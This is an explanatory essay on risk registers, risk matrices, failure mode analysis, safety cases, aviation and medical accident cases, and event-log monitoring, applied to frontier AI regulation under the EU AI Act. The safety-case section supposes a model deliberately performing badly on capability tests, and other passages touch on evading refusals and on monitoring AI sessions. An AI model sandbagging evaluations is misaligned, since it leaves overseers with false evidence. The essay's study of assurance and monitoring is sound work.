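| Residual risk | Acceptable | A guess based on the guesses above |
| Owner | Head of cyber safety | Known |
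| Next review | Before the next release | Known |

Some more invented numbers show how much the guesses matter. Suppose 20 criminals a year try to use the model for a serious attack and the safeguards stop 90% of them, so two get its help. If the model is good enough for 0.1% of assisted attempts to succeed, the expected number of successful attacks is

20 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.002 a year

or one every 500 years. If 20% succeed, the result is 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years. A developer that has never tested the model can't say which figure is closer, and the 90% is a guess as well.

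ISO 14971 sensibly requires a maker that cannot estimate the probability of a harm to list the possible consequences and work from those. The accurate entry for likelihood in the sample row would be "unknown until tested".

### When the matrix gets the order wrong

Many registers convert the two estimates into a priority using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that these grids can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

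This can happen even in a simple matrix. Suppose the loss scale ends at $100 million, a loss above $50 million counts as high, and so does a yearly probability above 50%. Hazards that are high on both measures are red, those high on only one are amber, and the rest are green.

- Hazard A has a 40% chance of causing a $35 million loss. Its expected loss is 0.40 × 35 = $14 million, and the matrix makes it green.
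- Hazard B has a 65% chance of causing a $10 million loss. Its expected loss is 0.65 × 10 = $6.5 million, and the matrix makes it amber.

A manager who works through the amber hazards first would deal with B before A, although A's expected loss is more than twice as large.

Many other values give the same result. If you write the losses as fractions of $100 million, the probability and the loss add up to 0.75 for both hazards. Among all hazards with that sum, the green ones have expected losses of $12.5 million or more and the amber ones have less, so a coin toss would identify the larger expected loss more often than the colours would. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this, where the more severe hazards are also the less frequent ones.

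That pattern is common among AI hazards, since chatbots often make small errors and catastrophes are rare. Another problem is that the top severity band usually has no upper limit. If it starts at $1 billion, California's property-damage threshold for a catastrophe, then a $1 billion outage and a $500 billion one get the same severity score. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox's work in which a US military safety standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order.

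Cox recommends keeping risk matrices, but using them with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. A matrix can separate a trivial hazard from a frequent and deadly one, but it is a poor way to decide which of several serious hazards deserves an expensive test.

Another popular method, failure mode and effects analysis, multiplies scores instead of using a grid. A team goes through a process step by step, lists how each step could fail and scores each failure, usually out of ten, for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. The product of the three scores determines the failure's priority. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 48 of 62 studies in that field used this method.

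The scores only give an order, so a severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, show the problem with multiplying them. Scores of 3, 8 and 8, with severity first, give 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point to severity raises the first total to 256 but the second to only 216. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, also found that different procedures for settling a team's scores can put the same failures in a different order.

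### Would another team list the same hazards?

More accurate risk calculations would not help with a hazard that is missing from the list. Researchers have tested how complete such lists are by having two teams identify the hazards in the same process.

In 2009, Shebl and colleagues had 14 staff, in teams from two hospitals in the same English health trust, analyse the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can be toxic at high doses. Westgard (2012) summarises the results in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*. Each team found about 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams didn't agree on any of the top five, and one team's risk scores totalled 4,518 while the other's totalled 1,165.

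Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because two hospitals can do the same job differently. A comparison of only one pair of teams also can't separate the weakness of the method from the habits of the people who used it. The 2012 study's comparison with real incidents is therefore more informative. Shebl and colleagues looked at 22 relevant incidents that staff at the hospitals had reported between January 2006 and January 2009. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Of the nine they missed, seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

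The teams had relied on their own experience, and searching the hospitals' database would have alerted them to omitted doses. But twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and staff don't report everything. The database also couldn't show whether the teams had overlooked a rare disaster that had never happened there.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups of five, matched by profession, worked on the same day with the same facilitators and map of the service's tasks. One group spent six hours on a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on a structured "what if" discussion and listed 61.

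Only 16 of the 72 risks had a full match on the shorter list, and 14 more had a partial match. The group in the longer session gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it also marked for further analysis. None of these had a full match on the other group's list, and seven had no match at all, including recording an incorrect dose.

Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many risks there were in total, with a method that biologists use to count fish. If a second catch contains 37% of the fish marked in the first, then it probably contains about 37% of all the fish in the lake. Counting partial matches as half, the six-hour group found 37% of the risks on the other list, so the total should be around

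72 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 195

and a more exact formula gives 190. Together the two groups had found about 110 different risks, which would leave some 80 that neither had listed.

The estimate is rough because the researchers had to decide what counted as a match, and their first independent judgements agreed only moderately. It may also be too low. The formula assumes that all risks are equally easy to find, but obvious ones are likely to turn up on both lists and inflate the overlap. The shared task map would also have inflated it.

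The map also caused a more serious problem. It covered only tasks under the clinic's own control, so both groups largely missed communication with family doctors and other services, which earlier incident investigations had identified as a major weakness. One group raised whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure. Neither group mentioned needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples. Even so, nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

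Both studies are small, and neither involved AI. But the participants were analysing work they or their colleagues did every week. A team listing the hazards of a new frontier model has less experience to draw on, so a single workshop is unlikely to produce a more complete list. An AI developer can devote more time and more specialists to the task, which should help, though I know of no comparable two-team test on a frontier model.

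### The Therac-25

Sometimes a hazard is listed, but the estimate next to it is worthless. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes such a case. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent a dangerous beam. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

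In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an accident and works back through its possible causes. The company assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and its report stated, "Any residual software errors are not included in the analysis." AECL still assigned a probability of one in a hundred billion to the computer selecting the wrong energy, and four in a billion to it selecting the wrong mode. It justified neither number, and both apparently covered only hardware failures.

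Hospitals in the US and Canada installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from them, and some of those patients died. A hospital physicist estimated that the first patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. A typical treatment is about 200 rads.

AECL kept producing precise figures. After the second accident, it suspected a faulty switch, redesigned the part and claimed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. It also admitted that it could not be sure of the accident's cause, which Leveson and Turner think was probably a software error. Four more overdoses followed. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a possible overdose, AECL replied that an overdose was impossible.

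*Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes a later safety review that did include software. AECL gave every software failure the same rate, 10^-4 per hour. Leveson and Turner compare this to assuming one failure rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. But AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The consultant could not establish high confidence in two critical functions, so AECL added locks that worked independently of the computer.

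Those locks probably did more for safety than any of the probabilities. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to two deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware locks limited the consequences. The locks worked whether or not anyone knew about the error. An AI developer can get some of the same protection by running a model without access to the internet or important systems, which limits the damage from abilities missing from the developer's register.

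A single notorious accident shows that readers should ask where a probability came from, especially a very small one, though it can't show how often companies invent them. A developer could rate cyberattacks "very unlikely" because its model refuses most requests for help with hacking. But refusals don't measure how well the model can hack, and a user who got around them might get very capable help.

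### The risks that the Code of Practice names

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers less freedom to leave out risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess the four risks the Code names, including cyberattacks.

The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, which reproduces the Code's text, says that for each systemic risk a developer identifies, it must write scenarios, gather background information, run model evaluations, and model and estimate the risk. The developer in the sample row could no longer guess the likelihood of a cyberattack without testing what the model can do. This is the clearest case in which a duty to keep a register also produces evidence, the first step of the detection chain.

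A good list would also have helped the hospital teams, since anyone who had read the incident database would have included omitted doses. Lists are less reliable for dangers that haven't occurred before. Suppose thousands of copies of one model manage investments, react identically to a piece of news and cause a market crash. None of the four named risks covers this, because it involves no weapons, hacking or manipulation, and the model is doing what its users asked.

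The Code requires signatories to look for other systemic risks through a structured process. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a principle that developers should consider current trends in research and adoption when doing this. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. These forecasts are useful for planning, but they concern risks for which the developer has already defined tiers.

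Experts have not settled on a fuller list. Feakins and colleagues write that it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should identify, and ask who should decide this if regulators are going to judge the result. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report with contributors from Chinese technology companies and from universities in several countries, divides the field differently from the Code. Its five areas include failures of critical systems and long-term social effects, such as those on employment. It places loss of control, deception and self-replication in a catastrophic category, and says the conditions that could trigger these risks remain poorly understood. For such risks, it recommends capability tests before deployment, with thresholds set in advance.

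### What registers are good for

Even an incomplete register can be valuable, partly because it gives each hazard an owner. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. The Code also requires signatories to define responsibilities for systemic risk at all levels of the company. If the head of cyber safety has to sign the sample row, they have a reason to ask for a test before writing "acceptable".

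The owner also has to consider whether the controls create new risks. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer trains a model on human feedback to stop it from giving out weapons information. This training can make the model more inclined to flatter its users, so the owner has to decide whether to accept that risk. Without a written record of the decision, people who notice the flattery a year later may not know that anyone accepted the risk.

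Registers also let outsiders see some omissions, such as an empty likelihood cell or an entry for cyberattacks that lists no test for them. Somebody still has to follow up, and nobody did for many unfinished entries in the hazard records of Britain's Nimrod aircraft.

The hospital studies suggest that having several teams list hazards separately, then combining the lists, is an easy way to find hazards that are missing altogether. In a 2012 editorial that Westgard quotes, Franklin, Shebl and Barber wrote that one failure mode and effects analysis in healthcare takes an average of 96 hours of staff time. That is a burden for a hospital ward but very little for a company that trains frontier models. The teams should start from different descriptions of the model and its uses, so that a gap in one description doesn't carry over to every list.

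The AI Office could make a similar comparison across companies. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. If most of them list a hazard and one does not, the Office can ask that developer why. In 2025, however, the same experts warned that nobody at the Office had the job of scanning the AI frontier, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit. Such a unit would need to look beyond the developers' lists, because companies that hire from the same laboratories and read the same research are likely to overlook some of the same hazards.

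## Process records and safety cases in software assurance

A developer that has listed a hazard still has to show that its product is safe from it. Makers of critical software do this in two main ways. In civil aviation, they keep records to prove that they followed a prescribed process. In Britain's nuclear, rail and defence industries, they usually write a safety case, which argues from evidence that the system is safe enough. AI law borrows from both. The EU's technical file is mostly a set of records, while the Code of Practice's Model Report, in which a developer must justify why its model's risks are acceptable, is closer to a safety case.

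### What aircraft software developers record

The main standard for software in airliners is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, a US organisation whose committees bring together manufacturers, regulators and other experts. As Rushby (2015) explains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, engineers first determine how a software failure would affect the aircraft, and the severity of that effect sets the software's level. The levels run from A, where a failure could prevent the plane from flying and landing safely, to E, where it would not affect the plane or the pilot's workload.

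The level determines how many "objectives" the developer must meet. The previous version, DO-178B, had 66 for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. DO-178C has 71 for Level A. One objective might be to review the software's requirements, and another to trace each requirement to the code and to a test. The developer can choose its methods, but someone independent of the development team has to check some of the work. The plans, review records, test results and problem reports go into the project's files, and the developer summarises them for the regulator.

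Level A also requires more thorough testing. Suppose a program sounds an alarm when the plane is low and its wheels are up. At Level B, two tests are enough, one in which the alarm sounds and one in which it doesn't. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the result on its own, which takes three tests: low with wheels up, low with wheels down, and high with wheels up. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests at Level A, while two could still be enough at Level B.

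Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that none of the standard's objectives directly measures how the software affects the safety of the plane. The standard takes the safety requirements from an earlier analysis of the whole aircraft and checks that the software meets them. If that analysis is wrong, the software can satisfy every objective and still be dangerous.

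### One claim under both approaches

A safety case consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Rushby shows how this differs from process records by reconstructing the argument behind one section of DO-178C. The section covers how a software team turns the aircraft's requirements into more detailed software requirements.

| | Process records | Safety case |
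|---|---|---|
| Claim | Not stated | The detailed requirements correctly represent what the aircraft needs from the software |
| Argument | Not stated | They do so if they leave nothing out, state everything accurately and add nothing that the aircraft doesn't need |
| Evidence | Results of the reviews that the standard lists | Results of reviews chosen to support each part of the argument |

The evidence may be identical in both columns, but the safety case gives a reader more to disagree with because the developer must explain what each review is for. DO-178C lists five further objectives in the same section, such as making sure that the requirements can be verified, without explaining why they are there. Rushby suggests that some of them exist to make the main reviews more trustworthy. The lack of explanation makes it harder for a developer who wants to use a new method to show, as required,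 that it would do the same job as the old one.

A written argument can also expose a bad assumption. In one of Rushby's examples, a developer argues that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. The argument holds only if the plane has no other mode of operation. An AI developer might argue that its model is safe when it answers questions and when it writes code, but overlook what happens when customers retrain it. A reader can notice the omission because the developer has listed the cases it considered.

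### Aviation's good record

Daniels (2014) examined the accident record in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, at a time when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. Investigators had not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to a software failure. Rushby adds that some incidents resulted from faulty requirements that the software had carried out correctly.

It is hard to know how much of this success is due to the standard. Graydon and Holloway note that careful developers might produce both good records and safe software, in which case the records needn't be the cause of the safety. At a workshop they held on the question in 2014, several participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without any standards. Assessors also apply the standard differently, so two certified programs may have received very different scrutiny.

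Pilots also deserve some of the credit for aviation's accident record. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a Boeing 777 that left Perth in August 2005 with a failed motion sensor. The computer had recorded the failure, but a software flaw meant that it didn't recheck the sensor after a restart. The instruments indicated both that the plane was flying too fast and that it was about to stall. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, but the automatic throttle made the plane climb 2,000 feet before the pilot eventually landed safely. Because there was no accident, the accident record doesn't reflect the serious software error that had got through certification.

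Daniels worries that if nobody knows why the standard works, a company trying to save money could drop the part that makes it work. He proposes having engineers verify some existing open-source software to each level in turn and count the defects they find, which would at least show how many more defects the extra work catches.

### What researchers found in certified code

*Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) comes closest to such a test. German's group at QinetiQ, a British defence research company, used static analysis, which examines code without running it, on military aircraft software. They found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code.

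The programming language made a much larger difference. Programs in C averaged one anomaly every 6 to 38 lines, compared with one every 40 in Ada and one every 250 in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for critical systems. About 1% of all anomalies had safety implications. A military aircraft has roughly half a million lines of safety-critical software. At the average rate for Ada, that software would contain about 12,500 anomalies, of which 125 might affect safety.

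The National Research Council took German's comparison as a sign that Level A's extra testing did little to find the serious defects that remained. In a survey the Council cites, 59% of respondents said that this kind of testing rarely found errors, and 12% said it never did. But German didn't run a controlled experiment. Level A programs may be harder to write, so the extra testing could have brought their defect rate down to that of easier programs. The two levels also shared 65 of their 66 objectives, so comparing them provides almost no evidence about whether following the standard helps.

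The Council had more direct evidence about computer security, where it called certification a "dismal failure". Under a scheme called the Common Criteria, evaluators mostly read documents about a product's security features. Microsoft put Windows 2000 through an evaluation that cost many millions of dollars and finished about three years after the product's release, but users continued to find security flaws in the product. For its successor, Windows Server 2003, Microsoft had engineers think through possible attacks and scan the code for errors. Before it had been evaluated, Windows Server 2003 had about half as many critical flaws in use as Windows 2000.

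This is a single comparison by a company judging its own products, and a member of the Council's committee had taken part in it. Still, the explanation is plausible. The Council compares the scheme to judging a building's security by checking the door locks, when a burglar could climb through an unguarded window.

### The evidence for safety cases

The Council recommended something close to a safety case, with explicit claims, evidence for them, and enough expertise to connect the two, though it had little proof that this would work better.

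Safety cases spread partly in response to disasters. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended them for Britain's offshore industry. Rushby reports that the industry's reportable accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade. However, Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator in those years, and the disaster itself gave companies reasons to be more careful.

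In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say there is only weak empirical evidence that safety cases work, although all three work at the University of York, where much of the method was developed. The main review of the question relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners. Habli and colleagues outline a better study that would compare safety cases with hazard logs and DO-178C records and count safety events caused by software over five years. They doubt that industry would pay for it.

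They also suggest that a detailed argument might help most where engineers have less experience to rely on. They think a more rigorous argument might make very little difference for the wheel brakes of an ordinary airliner, but might prevent accidents with software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport. If that is right, frontier AI should benefit more than most technologies, but nobody has tested the hypothesis.

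In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), two NASA researchers examined twelve methods for computing how far to trust a safety argument and found that nine of them gave implausible answers in some cases. A safety case that reports 99% confidence may therefore be no more reliable than one that gives no number.

### The Nimrod

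On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot-air pipe. The pipe's position near the fuel system was a decades-old design flaw that anyone inspecting that part of the plane for fire risks could have seen.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, drew up its safety case with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the loss of Nimrod XV230, concluded that preparing the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards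 "Open" and 30% "Unclassified".

An open hazard is one that somebody still has to deal with, so the records showed that the work was unfinished. But BAE Systems presented it to the ministry as complete without making clear how much remained. QinetiQ gave its support without reading the company's reports, and the ministry's team accepted them. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a form to fill in. Detection failed at the stage where someone had to read the records.

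The inquiry found similar faults in many of the ministry's other safety cases. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's list, which includes excessive length, obscure language, failure to concentrate on the major hazards and routine outsourcing to consultants. The ministry accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations and created an independent regulator for military aviation.

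Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, believed that XV230 would not have been lost if the Nimrod's safety case had been prepared with proper care (quoted in Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). He made that judgement in hindsight, but it is reasonable because the flaw was visible and the hazard was of a familiar kind. A careful team might have much more trouble with a hazard that no one had met before.

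### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when the g-force was high and a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air also gave a high reading. Each activation could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

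In 2016, after test flights revealed handling problems at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover them. It raised the limit on how far each activation could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition at low speed, so one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could set the system off. MCAS could activate again after the pilot had corrected it. The stabiliser could tilt a little under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could take it to its limit, compared with about eight before the change.

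The safety assessment that Boeing had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still contained the old figure. Boeing did not submit a new assessment because the change affected low-speed flight, and it considered high speed more dangerous. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers later told the US Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about it.

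Another weakness of the assessment was Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other warnings that a faulty angle sensor would trigger at the same time.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

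MCAS did what its requirements specified, so better records of the coding and testing would not have revealed the danger. A safety case might have helped if it had stated that the system was safe partly because it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. An engineer changing that limit could then have looked up which claims depended on it. But someone would still have had to reopen the argument, and Boeing's staff did not think the change was important enough.

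AI developers face the same problem whenever they update a model. Under the Code of Practice, they judge for themselves whether a change is serious enough to require a new risk assessment, and an update that looks minor may not have been tested for new abilities.

### Probative blindness

The Nimrod's safety case failed to find the fire hazard and also did some harm by giving people a reason to stop looking. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) call this kind of problem "probative blindness", where safety work makes people more confident in a system even though the work could not have revealed that the system was dangerous. They find it both in past accidents and in everyday safety work.

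To detect it, ask how often a dangerous system would pass. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and it goes through a review that passes 95% of safe systems and 90% of dangerous ones. After a pass, the chance that it is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095

or 9.5%, so you have learned almost nothing. If the review passed only 20% of dangerous systems, the chance would drop to about 2.3%. Both reviews might produce the same certificate. A manager who cancels a planned test because of the weaker one has made the system less safe.

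The same activity can detect one danger and miss another. Thorough code testing can reveal that an alarm doesn't sound at the specified altitude, but it won't reveal that engineers specified the wrong altitude. Similarly, a review of an AI developer's file can reveal that the developer skipped a test, but not that the system has an ability no test covers.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI has grown quickly since 2024. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has made them a research topic. The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, also discusses safety cases.

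Researchers at the institute have published sketches of what such a case might contain. One is an "inability" argument that a model is safe to release because it can't give serious help with a cyberattack. The evidence is that the model failed a set of hacking tests. Feakins and colleagues complain that part of the sketch goes directly from evidence to claim without an argument in between. Without that step, the sketch doesn't explain why a model that could help with an attack would have passed those tests.

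Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, objects, in Hawkins's summary, that people who write a safety case tend to start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for support, which is confirmation bias. Inability arguments, which claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, are especially vulnerable to it, because a low test score supports the developer's conclusion and the easiest way to get one is to test with little effort. Even an honest team with a launch date may investigate a surprisingly high score for a week and accept a surprisingly low one the same afternoon.

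Writing the safety case late can make this worse. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for treating it as a justification that a developer writes when the model is ready for release. In other industries, engineers are supposed to start it during design, while they can still change the product cheaply. The developer of a finished frontier model has already spent heavily on training and has strong reasons to want a favourable answer. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, throughout development. That is true of safety cases done well, but the Nimrod's was done badly, and regulators will have to deal with both kinds.

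Hawkins answers Leveson by making the search for problems part of the method. The developer treats the main claim as something to test. After writing each layer of the argument, the developer looks for ways the layer could be wrong and deals with them before moving on. Independent reviewers then examine the whole case, and the developer updates it when the system changes. Rushby recommends a similar search for "defeaters", reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

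An inability argument has some obvious defeaters. The model may have refused to answer when it was able to, or deliberately performed badly. The testers may have given it too little computing time, or left out a method that an attacker could use. Most of these defeaters suggest a further test, so writing a safety case properly can produce new evidence. This is its main advantage over a file of records. But a list of defeaters can be as incomplete as a list of hazards, and a developer under pressure will find it easiest to list the ones it can answer.

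Outside reviewers are the best protection against that, and Rushby worries most that there won't be enough of them. Many experts scrutinise a shared standard such as DO-178C, but perhaps only the developer and the regulator will read a safety case written for one product. He therefore recommends building most cases from templates that the wider community has examined. Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety arguments into fixed rules, since each system needs its own argument. A template could avoid this problem by setting the questions and leaving the answers to the developer.

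None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues examined stated concretely what test result would have led the developer to withhold the model, though this would be useful to know.

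## Event logs as a means of detection and of reconstruction

People write technical files, risk registers and safety cases, so these documents usually cover only the dangers their writers thought of. Software creates an event log automatically while a system runs, so the log can contain evidence of a danger nobody foresaw. Someone still has to find that evidence among possibly millions of ordinary entries.

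### What Article 12 requires

datenschutz-notizen, a German data-protection blog, explains that the logs Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems have three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk, monitoring the product after sale, and monitoring how organisations use it. In the blog's examples, logs could reveal that a recruitment tool has begun rejecting applicants from one region, that a hospital's triage system performs worse on busy night shifts, or that bank staff approve every credit recommendation without examining it.

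The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as identifying faces in camera footage. These logs must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide for themselves which events are relevant.

Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, and for longer if the system's purpose requires it. But logs often contain personal data, which data-protection law bars companies from keeping for longer than necessary. The blog suggests that the six-month minimum helps companies here by giving them a legal reason to keep logs for at least that long.

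A related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, adds a common set of logging capabilities and a common structure for log entries. It is designed for use alongside a risk management system. This makes sense for known hazards, since a provider can use its risk register to decide what to log. But the provider may then fail to log a hazard that isn't in the register.

### What the logs leave out

Suppose a recruitment tool ranks an applicant fortieth at 10:02 and a recruiter clicks "reject" at 10:03. An ordinary log would record both events, but not whether the recruiter had read the application, had the authority to overrule the tool, or believed the tool had already made the decision.

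*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the logs companies typically keep, which cover inputs, outputs, times, software versions and errors, are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems make decisions together. Many serious failures come from confusion about who is supposed to check what, so the paper proposes also recording when authority passes from one party to another, what role the system was meant to play and actually played, when a person checked it, how misunderstandings were corrected and who owned the final decision.

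The paper applies its proposal to an invented hiring process and to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A transcript of the chat would contain the wrong answer, but not the name of the person responsible for keeping the chatbot's answers consistent with the airline's policy. The two examples show that this gap exists, but not how common it is. The extra entries could also become a formality, because a recruiter who approves recommendations without reading them can just as easily tick a box to confirm having reviewed them.

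Logs can also be accurate but incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that used software to record the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. The company excluded 82 because the software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these, the software had stopped at exactly its size limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The records correctly described what the software had read, so a check for tampering would have found nothing wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that important records state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what was excluded.

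### Storing a log and monitoring it

A company can get a warning from its logs only if software or people examine the entries while there is still time to intervene. The AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems, but it doesn't specify how much of a log anyone has to read.

Monitoring is difficult when the dangerous events are rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose people have 10 million sessions a day with an AI service, and 10 of them are dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

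9 ÷ (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0009

or about one in 1,100. Stefan Axelsson described the same problem in computer intrusion detection in 2000. The monitor seems accurate, with an error rate of only one in a thousand on harmless sessions, but there are a million times as many harmless sessions as dangerous ones.

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking all of them would take about 830 hours a day and require more than 100 full-time reviewers. A company that checked 100 randomly chosen alarms a day would find a dangerous session about once every 11 days. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one in 1.1 million harmless sessions.

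A second monitor can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it examines only the flagged sessions, keeps 8 of the 9 dangerous ones and dismisses 99% of the false alarms. The reviewers would then have 108 alarms a day, 8 of them real. This works only if the second monitor doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that AI systems built on the same underlying model tend to fail together, so a company would do better to build its two monitors on different models.

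### What happens to logs in computer security

Companies have kept security logs for decades, and investigators have studied how often victims notice a break-in themselves. Verizon's *2010 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 86% of victims had evidence of the breach in their log files, yet third parties discovered 61% of the breaches. In Verizon's 2012 report, that share was 92%. Many victims had produced and recorded the evidence, the first two steps of the detection chain, but nobody had read the records in time.

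The evidence may have been harder to spot than the 86% figure suggests. Verizon's investigators already knew that a break-in had happened and roughly what to look for. The victims would have had to pick out the same entries from many innocent ones.

More recent detection figures are better. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that in 52% of the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the victim found the first evidence itself, up from 43% in 2024. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the same data, adds that 34% of victims heard from an outside party. The remaining 14% presumably heard from the attackers, for example in a ransom note. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, compared with 146 days in 2015.

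In Mandiant's data, according to longform.social, intrusions had lasted a median of nine days when victims found them themselves, compared with 25 days when an outsider notified them. Good monitoring may not explain all of the 16-day difference, because some intrusions are easier to notice, and victims probably find those both sooner and without help. The data also exclude intrusions that nobody has discovered, so they understate the problem by an unknown amount.

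Even so, the trend is encouraging. Companies that invest in monitoring seem to catch many more intrusions than the victims in Verizon's early reports did, although about half still aren't the first to find the intrusion.

Some intruders stay hidden for longer than companies keep their logs. Kutscher reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 122 days in espionage cases and nearly 400 days in intrusions with one kind of malicious software. Companies that delete logs after 90 days can't find out how such an intruder got in. The AI Act's six-month minimum would help with the typical espionage case, but in a 400-day intrusion the first seven months of logs could be gone.

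### How airlines monitor flight data

Airlines routinely download the hundreds of measurements a modern airliner records, after ordinary flights as well as accidents, in a practice called flight-data monitoring. Software compares each flight with preset limits, such as a maximum speed on approach, and an analyst checks whether an alarm reflects a real event or a faulty sensor. If many crews descend too steeply towards the same runway, the airline can change its training or ask air traffic control to change the route. International rules require flight-data monitoring for planes heavier than 27 tonnes, although it is voluntary in the United States.

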